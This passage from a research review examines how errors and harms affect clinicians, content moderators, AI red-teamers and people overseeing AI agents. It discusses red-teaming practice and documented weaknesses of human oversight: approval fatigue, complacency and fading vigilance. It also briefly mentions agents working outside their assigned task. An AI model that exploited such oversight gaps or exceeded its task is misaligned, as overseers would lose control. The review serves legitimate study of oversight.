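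Vanhaecht and colleagues did not measure whether constant alertness made these doctors and nurses notice more. An overseer in this state might be better at telling rare failures from normal cases, or might equally just flag more of both and be worn out by the end of the shift.

### Does distress lead to more errors?

Many researchers suspect that errors cause distress and that this distress makes further errors more likely. The best-known evidence comes from *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy* (2006), in which West, Huschka and colleagues followed 184 trainee doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Every three months, the trainees reported whether they were concerned that they had made a major medical error. They said yes in 14.7 per cent of their replies.

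Reported errors and distress each predicted the other. After reporting an error, a trainee had 3.3 times the odds of screening positive for depression at the next survey (confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6) and scored 4.58 points higher for emotional exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 54. Each extra point of exhaustion was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of reporting an error in the following three months.

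Even if both associations are causal, errors and exhaustion would reinforce each other only weakly. An extra 4.58 points of exhaustion would multiply the odds of another error by about 1.36 (1.07 to the power of 4.58). That would raise the chance of reporting an error in the next quarter from 14.7 to about 19 per cent, or roughly 4 more errors per 100 trainees. Those errors would add only about 0.2 points of exhaustion per trainee. The effect would therefore die away, unless the exhaustion from one error lasted for years or other symptoms made the effect much stronger.

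A more serious problem is that the trainees reported their own errors, and nobody checked them against patients' records. An exhausted or depressed doctor may judge the same work more harshly, so a link from distress to later reported errors may not mean that patients are in more danger. The link from error to distress is hardly affected, because a doctor who wrongly believes they made a serious mistake can suffer as much as one who is right. *Hope Modified the Association between Distress and Incidence of Self-Perceived Medical Errors* (Hayashino, Utsugi-Ozaki and colleagues, 2012) has the same problem. It studied 836 Japanese hospital doctors, who reported 361 errors.

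Lack of sleep could cause both distress and errors, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole link between them. The National Academy of Medicine's *Association of Resident Fatigue and Distress with Perceived Medical Errors* summarises a later study of 356 trainees in which fatigue and distress were each independently associated with errors. Those errors were also self-reported.

The link between burnout and errors mostly disappears when researchers look for errors directly instead of relying on clinicians' own reports. *The relationship between resident burnout and safety-related and acceptability-related quality of healthcare* (2017) describes a study by Fahrenkopf and colleagues in which trainees with burnout reported more errors than other trainees, but a review of clinical records found no significant difference. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*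 (2021) includes a two-year study of 31 French intensive care units that found no significant association between burnout and either errors or adverse events.

Depression may be more dangerous to patients than burnout. According to *Burnout and Joy in the Profession of Critical Care Medicine*, symptoms of depression among staff in 31 French intensive care units were an independent risk factor for errors. Research on self-reported errors suggests the opposite. In *Association of Physician Burnout With Suicidal Ideation and Medical Errors*, Menon, Shanafelt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,354 US physicians and found that burnout was still associated with self-reported errors after adjustment for depression, but depression was not associated with them in the adjusted models. Perhaps burnout mainly changes how doctors rate their work and depression changes how well they do it, but nobody seems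 to have tested this.

Large pooled figures are inconclusive. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 20,643 physicians in which those with burnout had 2.72 times the odds of reporting an error. The physicians reported both their own burnout and their own errors, so a gloomy mood could have inflated both.

Other studies hint that distress changes decisions without necessarily causing errors. The 2021 review of observed outcomes mentions that Israeli primary care doctors with high burnout scores referred more patients for tests and to specialists. An exhausted overseer might likewise pass more cases to a superior. *The Impact of Patient Deaths on General Surgeons' Psychosocial Well-Being* (Akyol, Celik and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which patients stayed longer in intensive care and in hospital if they had surgery within 48 hours of their surgeon losing another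 patient during an operation. The surgeons may have operated less well or kept these patients in longer as a precaution.

### Wanting to leave and leaving

Akyol and colleagues also asked 480 Turkish surgeons how patients' deaths had affected their careers. Of the surgeons, 18.1 per cent had thought about taking a break, 11.9 per cent about giving up surgery, and 5.0 per cent about leaving their hospital. These answers fit the pooled estimate that about a fifth of surgeons feel an urge to leave.

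But a fifth is not obviously high. In *Well-Being Parameters and Intention to Leave Current Institution Among Academic Physicians* (2023), about a third of 18,719 US physicians, surveyed regardless of whether a patient of theirs had been harmed, had at least a moderate intention to leave their institution within two years. Leaving an institution is a smaller step than leaving medicine, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but many doctors consider leaving for other reasons.

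Most people who intend to leave stay, at least for a while. *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (2018) followed physicians at Stanford. Of the 133 who said in 2013 that they intended to leave within two years, 33 (24.8 per cent) had left by 2015, compared with 26 of the 333 who reported no such intention (7.8 per cent). Intention to leave is therefore a useful warning sign, but 26 of the 59 physicians who left had not reported it.

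The largest study of actual departures, *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, 2019), used insurance and malpractice records to follow 480,894 US physicians between 2008 and 2015. Physicians with one paid claim had 9 per cent higher odds of leaving practice than those with none (confidence interval 6 to 11 per cent), and those with five or more had 45 per cent higher odds (20 to 74 per cent). On average, 3.4 per cent of physicians left each year. At that rate, 9 per cent higher odds means about 3 more departures a year for every 1,000 physicians, and 45 per cent higher odds means about 15 more.

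Studdert also reports that 92.8 per cent of physicians with five or more claims continued to practise. This is probably a yearly rate, because about 22 per cent of all physicians in the study left at some point during it. Physicians with five or more claims who stayed treated 11 per cent fewer Medicare patients than those with none. They were no more likely to move to another area, but they had 2.4 times the odds of moving into solo practice, where they have no colleagues to notice a problem. Some may have had little choice, since a hospital can stop working with a doctor who has many claims.

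The study probably misses some of the departures that distress causes. It counts a claim from the year of payment, which may be years after the injury. A surgeon so shaken by a death that they quit within a month would appear in the data as having left without a claim. The study also leaves out unpaid claims, which are about 70 per cent of all claims, and harms that never led to a claim.

A smaller Danish study, *Malpractice litigation, workload, and general practitioner retirement* (Birkeland and Bogh, 2019), found no significant effect of patient complaints on retirement. It compared 330 family doctors who received a decision on a patient's complaint in 2007 with 409 who did not. By July 2016, about a third of the whole sample had retired from their clinics. Some doctors in the comparison group may have had complaints in other years, which would hide a modest effect. Doctors who shared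 a practice retired at about half the rate of those who worked alone. The Florida emergency doctors described earlier were also no more likely to retire after a malpractice allegation, although they saw fewer patients.

Clinicians may change roles more readily than they leave. *The impact of severe perinatal events on maternity care providers* (2024) reports that midwives, nurses and obstetricians moved away from the labour ward, gave up night shifts or went into outpatient care after traumatic births. Some took teaching or administrative jobs. Similarly, if an engineer stops approving AI agents' commands and goes back to writing software, the oversight team loses an experienced member, but the company's turnover figures don't change.

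Recent reviews do not establish whether clinicians who intend to leave actually do. *Repercussions of the second victim phenomenon on health care workers* (2026) lists 39 lasting effects, including PTSD, hypervigilance and early retirement. It cites six sources for people planning to change their job or role, but only one for early retirement. Both this paper and *The Symptoms and Impacts Experienced by Healthcare Professionals as Second Victims* (Jukarainen, Mahat and colleagues, 2025) are scoping reviews, which map what researchers have studied but do not estimate how often each effect occurs.

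### What happens when researchers survey only those who stayed?

Most of these surveys would miss clinicians who left medicine because of a harm. Akyol and colleagues excluded retired surgeons. Aikawa and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent of their respondents had left work after the incident, but people who never came back were unlikely to still be on a professional mailing list.

Distress looks rarer than it is when distressed clinicians leave before a survey, but more common when they are more likely than their colleagues to answer it. Suppose that 100 clinicians are involved in a harm and 20 become severely distressed. If the distressed leave at the same rate as the Stanford physicians who intended to leave, and the rest at the same rate as those who did not, about 17 per cent of the clinicians still there two years later will be distressed. If distressed clinicians are also twice as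 likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, the rate measured by the survey will be 29 per cent. In this example, the difference in response rates raises the measured rate by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times as much as departures lower it.

Departures are a greater problem for research on later decisions. The Canadian warfarin study, for example, included only doctors who treated patients with an irregular heartbeat both before and after the bleed. It therefore left out doctors who stopped treating such patients altogether, which is the largest change possible. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (2023) acknowledges a similar bias. Doctors with a paid claim leave practice more often, and a doctor who has left can't harm another patient, so the study understates how much more likely doctors with a past claim are than other doctors to have a later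 one.

Surveys of people who have left can fill part of the gap. The AMA's *4 top factors that drive physicians to give up clinical practice* reports that, in one survey of US physicians who had done so, the most common reasons were hassle (44.7 per cent), stress (44.5 per cent), unrealistic demands from patients (41.1 per cent) and a lack of professional satisfaction (38.4 per cent). Medical Economics (2026) reports that they left at an average age of 48. Involvement in a harm is not among the four reasons, but a doctor who cited stress may have been thinking of a patient who died.

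The same bias could mislead a manager who compares an oversight team's accuracy before and after a harm. If the two most shaken reviewers transfer to other work, the team's average may hold steady or improve, and the manager may conclude that the harm had no effect. To avoid this, the manager would have to track everyone involved on the day of the harm, including those who later transfer or resign.

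## What does the work do to content moderators and red-teamers?

Content moderators and red-teamers look at disturbing material as a routine part of the job, so they usually can't trace their distress to a single event, as clinicians often can to a particular patient. Researchers have measured moderators' health in many countries, but they know much less about red-teamers, or about how the work changes either group's judgment.

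### How many moderators become ill?

The most careful diagnoses come from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. About 26 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 49 per cent above the cut-off for probable depression.

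The team also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. In this part of the study, trained interviewers made diagnoses as well.

| Result | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off for PTSD (questionnaire) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the cut-off for depression (questionnaire) | 42.1% | 30.8% |
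| Current mood disorder (interview) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression (interview) | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one, so the questionnaire scores don't establish that a quarter of moderators have PTSD. Because the sample is so small, the true rate among similar moderators could be anywhere from almost zero to about 26 per cent.

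The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison workers', but the scoring made a gap almost inevitable. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Seeing violence on a screen qualifies if it is part of the job, so all 19 moderators had a qualifying trauma, compared with one of the 26 comparison workers. The other 25 apparently scored zero.

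The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. All three people with a current mood disorder were moderators. If both jobs carried the same risk, chance would produce that result about 7 per cent of the time. More moderators than comparison workers had also had major depression in the past, though some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed detectably in depression. The comparison workers may have been under strain themselves, since many drank at hazardous levels, and a healthier comparison group might have made the moderators look worse.

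Larger surveys also find a lot of distress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found moderate to severe distress in over a quarter of the 160 moderators surveyed at an international company.

The worst figures come from Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On a ten-question scale where scores above 20 indicate at least moderate-to-severe distress, the moderators averaged 21.9, compared with 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's sample. The samples differ in important ways, since Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited volunteers through online groups for moderators, and 62 per cent had already left the job. But the 44 who were still moderating for TikTok averaged 17.2, so the large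 share of former workers doesn't explain the whole gap.

Comparisons between countries also depend on whether a questionnaire works equally well in each. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) examined 143 studies that tested questionnaires in related occupations such as nursing and social work. It identified 12 questionnaires that researchers could adapt for moderators. It also found serious gaps in testing in the regions where moderation is common, so a cut-off score that identifies depression in Seattle may not identify it in Nairobi or Manila.

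### Is the material to blame, or the working conditions?

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the organisation and a person's way of coping matter as well as the dose of distressing material. In both samples, the number of hours a day people spent on such material predicted neither PTSD symptoms nor depression. A poorer workplace culture, measured with 13 questions on topics such as access to counselling, was associated with more depression in both samples, but not with more PTSD. It predicted neither condition three months later.

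This is weak evidence that hours don't matter. Most of the moderators spent four hours a day or less on distressing material, probably because their employers limited it, so the study can't show what eight hours would do. The statistical model also controlled for how often people had intrusive memories of the material and how much the worst one upset them. If longer hours cause more of these memories, and the memories cause depression, the model's estimate leaves out part of the effect of hours.

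The difference between the two predictors was also small. In the international sample, each standard deviation of extra hours was associated with 0.10 standard deviations more depression, compared with 0.16 for each standard deviation of worse culture. A sample of 166 is too small to show that culture matters more. People who are depressed may also see their workplace more negatively.

Other surveys do link greater exposure to worse wellbeing. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* reports that moderators who saw distressing material more often were more distressed, as did Spence and DeMarco's later survey. In Africa, each step up a seven-step scale of frequency, from "rare" to "multiple times a day", was associated with a distress score 0.9 points higher. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and found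 that people with longer exposure slept worse. Research on police who investigate online child abuse is less consistent. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* reports that some studies find that the amount of exposure plays a major role, while others find no systematic relationship.

Exposure alone probably can't account for the distress among African moderators. Going from the lowest to the highest frequency of exposure corresponds to a difference of about 5.4 points, roughly half the 11-point gap between these moderators and Spence and DeMarco's sample. Working conditions, poverty, war at home or the way the researchers recruited volunteers may explain much of the rest.

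The survey did not measure pay, quotas or contracts, so the evidence about them comes from interviews with 15 of the moderators. They described job advertisements that mentioned "customer service" or "translation" but not violent videos. Some had moved to another country for the job and were living there on expired work permits, afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. One moderator, who had to review 20 reported videos an hour, said that when he finished early he had to keep refreshing an empty queue so the software would record him as busy. These accounts are detailed and consistent, but 15 interviews can't show how much each condition contributes to illness.

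The effects of the material are hard to separate from those of the working conditions, because quotas determine how much a moderator sees. Gonzalez and Matias cite a platform that required moderators to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. Confidentiality agreements may make exposure harder to bear by preventing moderators from talking about it at home. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told more people about their work had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression, although people who feel well may simply talk more.

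Negative thinking was the strongest predictor of symptoms in Gauthier's study, stronger than hours or culture. Moderators who often had thoughts such as "I'm a loser" had more symptoms, both at the time and three months later. Part of this link is circular, since such thoughts are themselves a sign of depression. But people do seem to differ in vulnerability before they start the job. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that a questionnaire designed for use before hiring predicted moderators' burnout and trauma symptoms. The job may still be partly responsible, because a vulnerable person might have stayed well in a different one.

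### Does long exposure change moderators' decisions?

Moderators often say that they get used to the material. A former Facebook moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that "seeing all these things becomes normal to you", and another recalled finding a car crash funny because it did not seem real. One worker Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that becoming "hardened" could cloud a person's judgment, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive at the same time.

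Whether desensitisation leads to worse decisions depends on what the moderator uses to decide. Someone applying a written rule, such as a ban on showing dead bodies, needs to recognise a body but not to be upset by it. A calm moderator may even do this better. In other cases, the emotional reaction is part of the evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" among the questions red-teamers have to answer. A tester who no longer feels uncomfortable about anything will answer it badly.

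Under signal detection theory, desensitisation could affect decisions in two ways, both of which produce the same number of misses. In the earlier example, an overseer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1.0 misses 16 of the 100 harmful cases among 10,000.

- If desensitisation makes every case seem half a unit less suspicious, the effect is the same as raising the threshold to 1.5. Misses rise to 31, and false alarms fall from 1,571 to 661.
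- If it dulls the reaction only to harmful cases, d′ falls to 1.5. Misses again rise to 31, but false alarms stay at 1,571.

A company that counted only the harmful posts moderators missed could not tell whether they had become more lenient or less able to distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. Telling them to be stricter would fully correct the first problem but not the second.

Gauthier, Abdelkadir and Zhang and their colleagues did not test whether either of these happens. They measured symptoms and asked about experiences, but did not measure how quickly or consistently moderators decide, or how many harmless posts they remove. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but it too relied on their own reports of how they felt. Bradbury, Spence and DeMarco call the evidence that exposure affects moderators'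 well-being, competence and productivity "mostly anecdotal". The review of police research also leaves open whether desensitisation protects investigators or harms them over time. Some employers already score moderators' accuracy, so they may have the data to find out whether the work changes moderators' judgment.

Two features of the job could reduce accuracy regardless of the moderator's state of mind. Fifteen seconds is very little time to understand a video in an unfamiliar context, and tools that protect moderators can also hide evidence. One moderator in Abdelkadir's study said that a feature that turns part of an image grey makes people miss violations, which lowers their accuracy scores. An employer that obscures images to protect moderators should check whether they still catch as many violations.

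Little is known about what happens when moderators learn that a post they missed led to real harm, partly because they seldom find out. Workers in Zhang's study wanted to hear how their cases ended, but the information was hard to get because the material was so sensitive. Two survey respondents described intrusive thoughts and guilt about past choices, though they did not say that anyone had been hurt. A moderator who never finds out that someone carried out a threat they left up cannot learn from the mistake or overreact to it.

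Those who do find out may hear about it from the news or an investigator, and would then face blame and publicity as well as knowing about the harm. These moderators may remove more posts, much as child-protection agencies removed more children from their families after publicised deaths. This is an inference from a different job, and none of these studies of moderators tests it.

### How many moderators leave?

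None of these studies provides a sound estimate of how many moderators leave each year. Nearly half of Zhang's respondents had been in their roles less than two years, and just over half of Abdelkadir's had done the work for two years or less. These figures suggest that careers are often short, but the respondents chose to take part, and in a fast-growing industry many people would be new even if nobody left. Moderators also don't always choose to leave. One African moderator described colleagues who learned two days before their contracts ended that the company would not renew them.

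Former moderators in Africa were in worse health than current ones. Among TikTok moderators, 47 per cent of former ones had at least moderate-to-severe distress, compared with 32 per cent of current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage from the work. Several of their interviewees described nightmares, isolation and fear for their children long after leaving.

Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. The most distressed moderators may have left first, already unwell while they were working. Unemployment may also contribute, since former moderators who had found another job scored 4.1 points lower for distress than those who had not. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but under any of them, a survey of current staff alone understates distress. Current and former TikTok moderators together had a rate of 38 per cent, six points higher than current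 moderators alone.

People can also leave the most distressing work without leaving the company. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. One of them described a team that checked a system for pornographic output. Men who were uncomfortable with the task moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave it to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. In a team like this, the work may end up with the people who complain least, even if it would harm others less.

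### What is different about red-teaming?

Unlike moderators, who judge content other people have made, red-teamers help to make the content they judge. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, break the task into three steps. The tester takes on the role of an attacker, such as a harasser or a terrorist, works out how that person would misuse the system, and judges how harmful the output is. Doing this well may require research. One tester told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language.

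The red-teamers in Zhang's survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with such material, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. If red-teamers suffer as much as moderators, the reason may be the role they play more than the amount they see.

The best evidence for this comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The researchers connect this with moral injury, the distress people feel when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Seven of the 22 interviewees did red-teaming, so the finding shows that this can happen but not how often.

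When the researchers later presented 11 challenges to 14 workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three the workers agreed with least. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding, because only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI.

A second group of claims relies on analogy. In an essay that presents no original study, Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers with undercover police officers, who sometimes lose their sense of who they are. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators. It cites actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas, and research that found more PTSD symptoms in US veterans who had killed someone than in other veterans, even after adjusting for how much violence each group had seen.

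The comparison with veterans is weak because red-teamers, unlike veterans who have killed someone, know that the output hurt nobody. Pendse and colleagues anticipate this objection and cite an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was unreal. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less so when they could communicate with the learner only through text, which is how many red-teamers work. The experiment supports the idea that pretend harm can be upsetting at the time, but it doesn't show that the distress lasts for months.

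Direct measurements are scarce and not all negative. Pendse and colleagues report that people who did early red-teaming for the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the task when the company measured their well-being. But they were temporary online workers, and the company had designed safety measures for them with expert advice. Someone who role-plays a child abuser every week for a year may have a different experience. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done red-teaming themselves, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that it takes "a deep emotional toll".

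Working from prepared prompts may make red-teaming easier to bear but less effective. A red-teamer in Zhang's study liked using a prepared list because it was reassuring not to have invented the prompts. This fits the drone experiment, in which people with only one option felt less responsible for the crash. But a manager in one of Ren's accounts told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any weakness that known attacks could expose. Prepared prompts are useful for checking that old faults have not returned, but someone still has to think of new attacks.

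### What if a fault the tester missed, or reported, later does harm?

A tester who missed a fault is in a similar position to a clinician who missed a diagnosis, but has far more possibilities to consider. Users can type almost anything into a chatbot, and no team can try it all, so a miss is weak evidence of carelessness, although it may not feel that way to the tester. Once an investigation has identified the prompt that led to the harm, hindsight bias can make it seem obvious that someone should have tried it. The definition of moral injury includes failing to prevent something, so it could apply even if the tester did nothing wrong. Testers may also get little credit when their work goes well. One told Zhang and colleagues that people notice red-teaming only "when something goes wrong".

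A tester who reported the fault and saw the company release the system anyway has less reason for guilt and more reason for anger. The closest evidence comes from Ren's interviews. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team paused the sensors that supplied an AI weather-forecasting system. Their leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks, and the engineers defending the system had no way to fix the weakness. These are the testers' own accounts, and neither tester described a resulting injury.

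Such experiences could change a tester's later work in opposite directions. Someone who has learned that serious findings cause trouble may look for milder ones, or stop reporting faults that are hard to prove. Someone whose ignored warning came true may start to report everything, including trivial faults, so that nobody can say there was no warning. The OpenAI reviewers who reportedly urged the company to alert the Canadian police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting could have reacted either way. Either reaction would make the reports less useful to the people who decide on a release, even if the tester were as skilled as before.

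Some testers may not know whether anyone acted on their report. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams identify ever get fixed. After a harm, a tester may remember raising something similar months earlier but not know whether it was the same fault, or whether a repair had failed. Neither the tester nor an investigator can find out without a dated record of the report and the company's answer.

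## Do people watch an AI system more closely after it fails?

In experiments, people often check an AI system's work more carefully after seeing it fail, but the extra care can fade within minutes or after a single good result. This is partly because attention declines during any long stretch in which nothing goes wrong.

### Why people miss rare signals on a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, infrequent signals, such as a clock pointer jumping two steps instead of one. They missed more signals as time went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review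 the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity or raise their threshold for reporting a signal. Early experiments supported both explanations. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them, but some of that fall may be an artefact. Most watchers raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to report anything, they catch fewer signals but their false alarm rate can barely fall. The standard formulas then show a loss of sensitivity. Lapses, in which a person looks away or daydreams, can have a similar effect. Klein and Feltmate accept these criticisms but reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls.

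The threshold may rise because people expect too many signals at first, then learn how rare they are and cut back until they report about as many as occur. An analysis of 30 studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, supports this explanation. This habit would make oversight worse. The overseer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and 100 harmful cases among 10,000, does best by stopping about 1,655 cases. If that overseer gradually cut back to stopping only 100, the threshold would rise from 1.0 to about 2.47 and misses would rise from 16 to 68, more than doubling the total cost. The same habit would also make an overseer who had become more cautious after a harm less cautious again as harmless cases accumulated.

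### Why reliable systems get less checking

People who monitor automation are also prone to complacency, checking the system less often than they should and so missing failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment the paper describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working manually.

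Checking a reliable system less is partly sensible, because each check is less likely to find a problem. But experience is a poor guide to very rare failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. One person would have to watch such a system continuously for more than 1,100 years to expect one failure.

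AI agents fail much more often than that, yet people also check them less over time. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) said they had a strong habit of verifying results. The researchers saw them check early in a session, then accept results that looked plausible as they tired and hurried to finish. Their trust in the system rose over the same period.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, the "irony of automation", that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from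 other kinds of automation. If its argument is right, an engineer alarmed by a failure may want to check an agent's code more carefully but no longer have the skill to do so.

### An experiment with a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how a visible failure affects later checking. Each of their 36 participants used an AI agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. The visible defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The function with the silent defect passed the same checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed.

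Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Their confidence was almost no guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners repaired 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

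In 65 of the 71 tasks where participants missed the defect, they did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but it was often too general to help. For example, one function was supposed to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

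The table shows how often participants repaired silent defects at different points. The first two rows and the last three each cover all 71 tasks.

| When the silent defect appeared | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| Second round | 18 of 35 | 51% |
| Before that round's visible failure | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
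| After the visible failure and one correct result | 1 of 11 | 9% |

The last two rows suggest that people check the next task better after they see a failure, and that one correct result is enough to undo the improvement. If so, participants relaxed far too soon. In the earlier example of a new system, it took 99 harmless cases to offset the extra caution justified by one harm, and this agent was getting two out of every three functions wrong.

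But the evidence for such a rapid decline is weak. The last row comes from only six people, and the published counts are slightly inconsistent. The last two rows add up to 13 repairs in 35 tasks, but Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants caught 40 per cent of silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14. If the extra repair belongs in the last row, the share there doubles to 18 per cent. Chance alone would then produce a difference this large between the two rows about one time in seven, even if every task were independent.

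The 9 per cent is also suspiciously low. If the extra care had only worn off, participants should have gone back to catching about 39 per cent. Perhaps a correct result after a failure is unusually reassuring, or the low figure may be due to chance, as it comes from only six people. Some defects were much harder to find than others, with repair rates from 8 to 75 per cent, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

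The improvement between rounds may be more relevant to overseers. By the second round, many participants had learned that they had approved faulty code, which is closer to involvement in a harm than seeing an automatic check fail. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted, and they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of tasks, up from 31 per cent. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice could explain the gain equally well, because everyone received the feedback before the second round.

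Better-aimed checks suggest higher sensitivity, but the main results don't include how often participants needlessly changed correct code, so a lower threshold could also have contributed. Missed defects also didn't hurt anyone, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort.

### Using a system less and checking it more

People can also respond to a failure by using the system less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

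People who had seen the tool make five errors bid only 6 cents less than those who had seen one. If the tool worked as well on the new diagrams as in the demonstration, each chance to use it was worth 20 cents less to them (25 cents rather than 45). Participants had to write their own prompts, and any doubts about doing that well might explain why the bids were low, but not why they changed so little. Mistakes on easy diagrams, which might seem more foolish, did not reduce bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

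Earlier research had suggested that people would react more strongly. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a person. Later studies found that this tendency varies with the situation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that people making numerical predictions sometimes give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. According to Anthis and colleagues, people's reactions also depend on whether the task seems objective and whether they can override the algorithm's answer.

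The results of the bidding and coding experiments are compatible because deciding to use a system and checking its work are different behaviours. A lower bid doesn't show how closely the bidder would inspect the diagram. Similarly, after an agent deletes patient records, one engineer might keep using it but read every command, while another might give it half as much work and skim its commands. The second engineer would approve half as many commands, which a manager could easily mistake for greater care.

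In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found people who responded like the first engineer. They asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about kinds of failure such as an agent working outside its assigned task. On five-point scales, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible, and were 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. They were also more likely to propose practical remedies, such as clearer instructions or checking by hand. One participant considered a failure only slightly serious and would probably delegate again, but now routinely reviewed every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

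The survey probably understates how much failures discourage people from using agents. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, so anyone who had stopped using agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. They also relied on participants' accounts of their own behavior. People may barely remember some failures, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific one before the researchers showed them examples.

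Trust and checking can also recover at different speeds. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator where they could watch YouTube while the car drove itself. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. For 20 of the people, this happened early in the drive. Their attention to the road rose after the first swerve but soon fell, and by the end there was no detectable increase from the start. Their trust took longer to return. A driver who still reports distrusting an automated car may therefore have already stopped watching it.

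### Would a serious harm have a longer effect?

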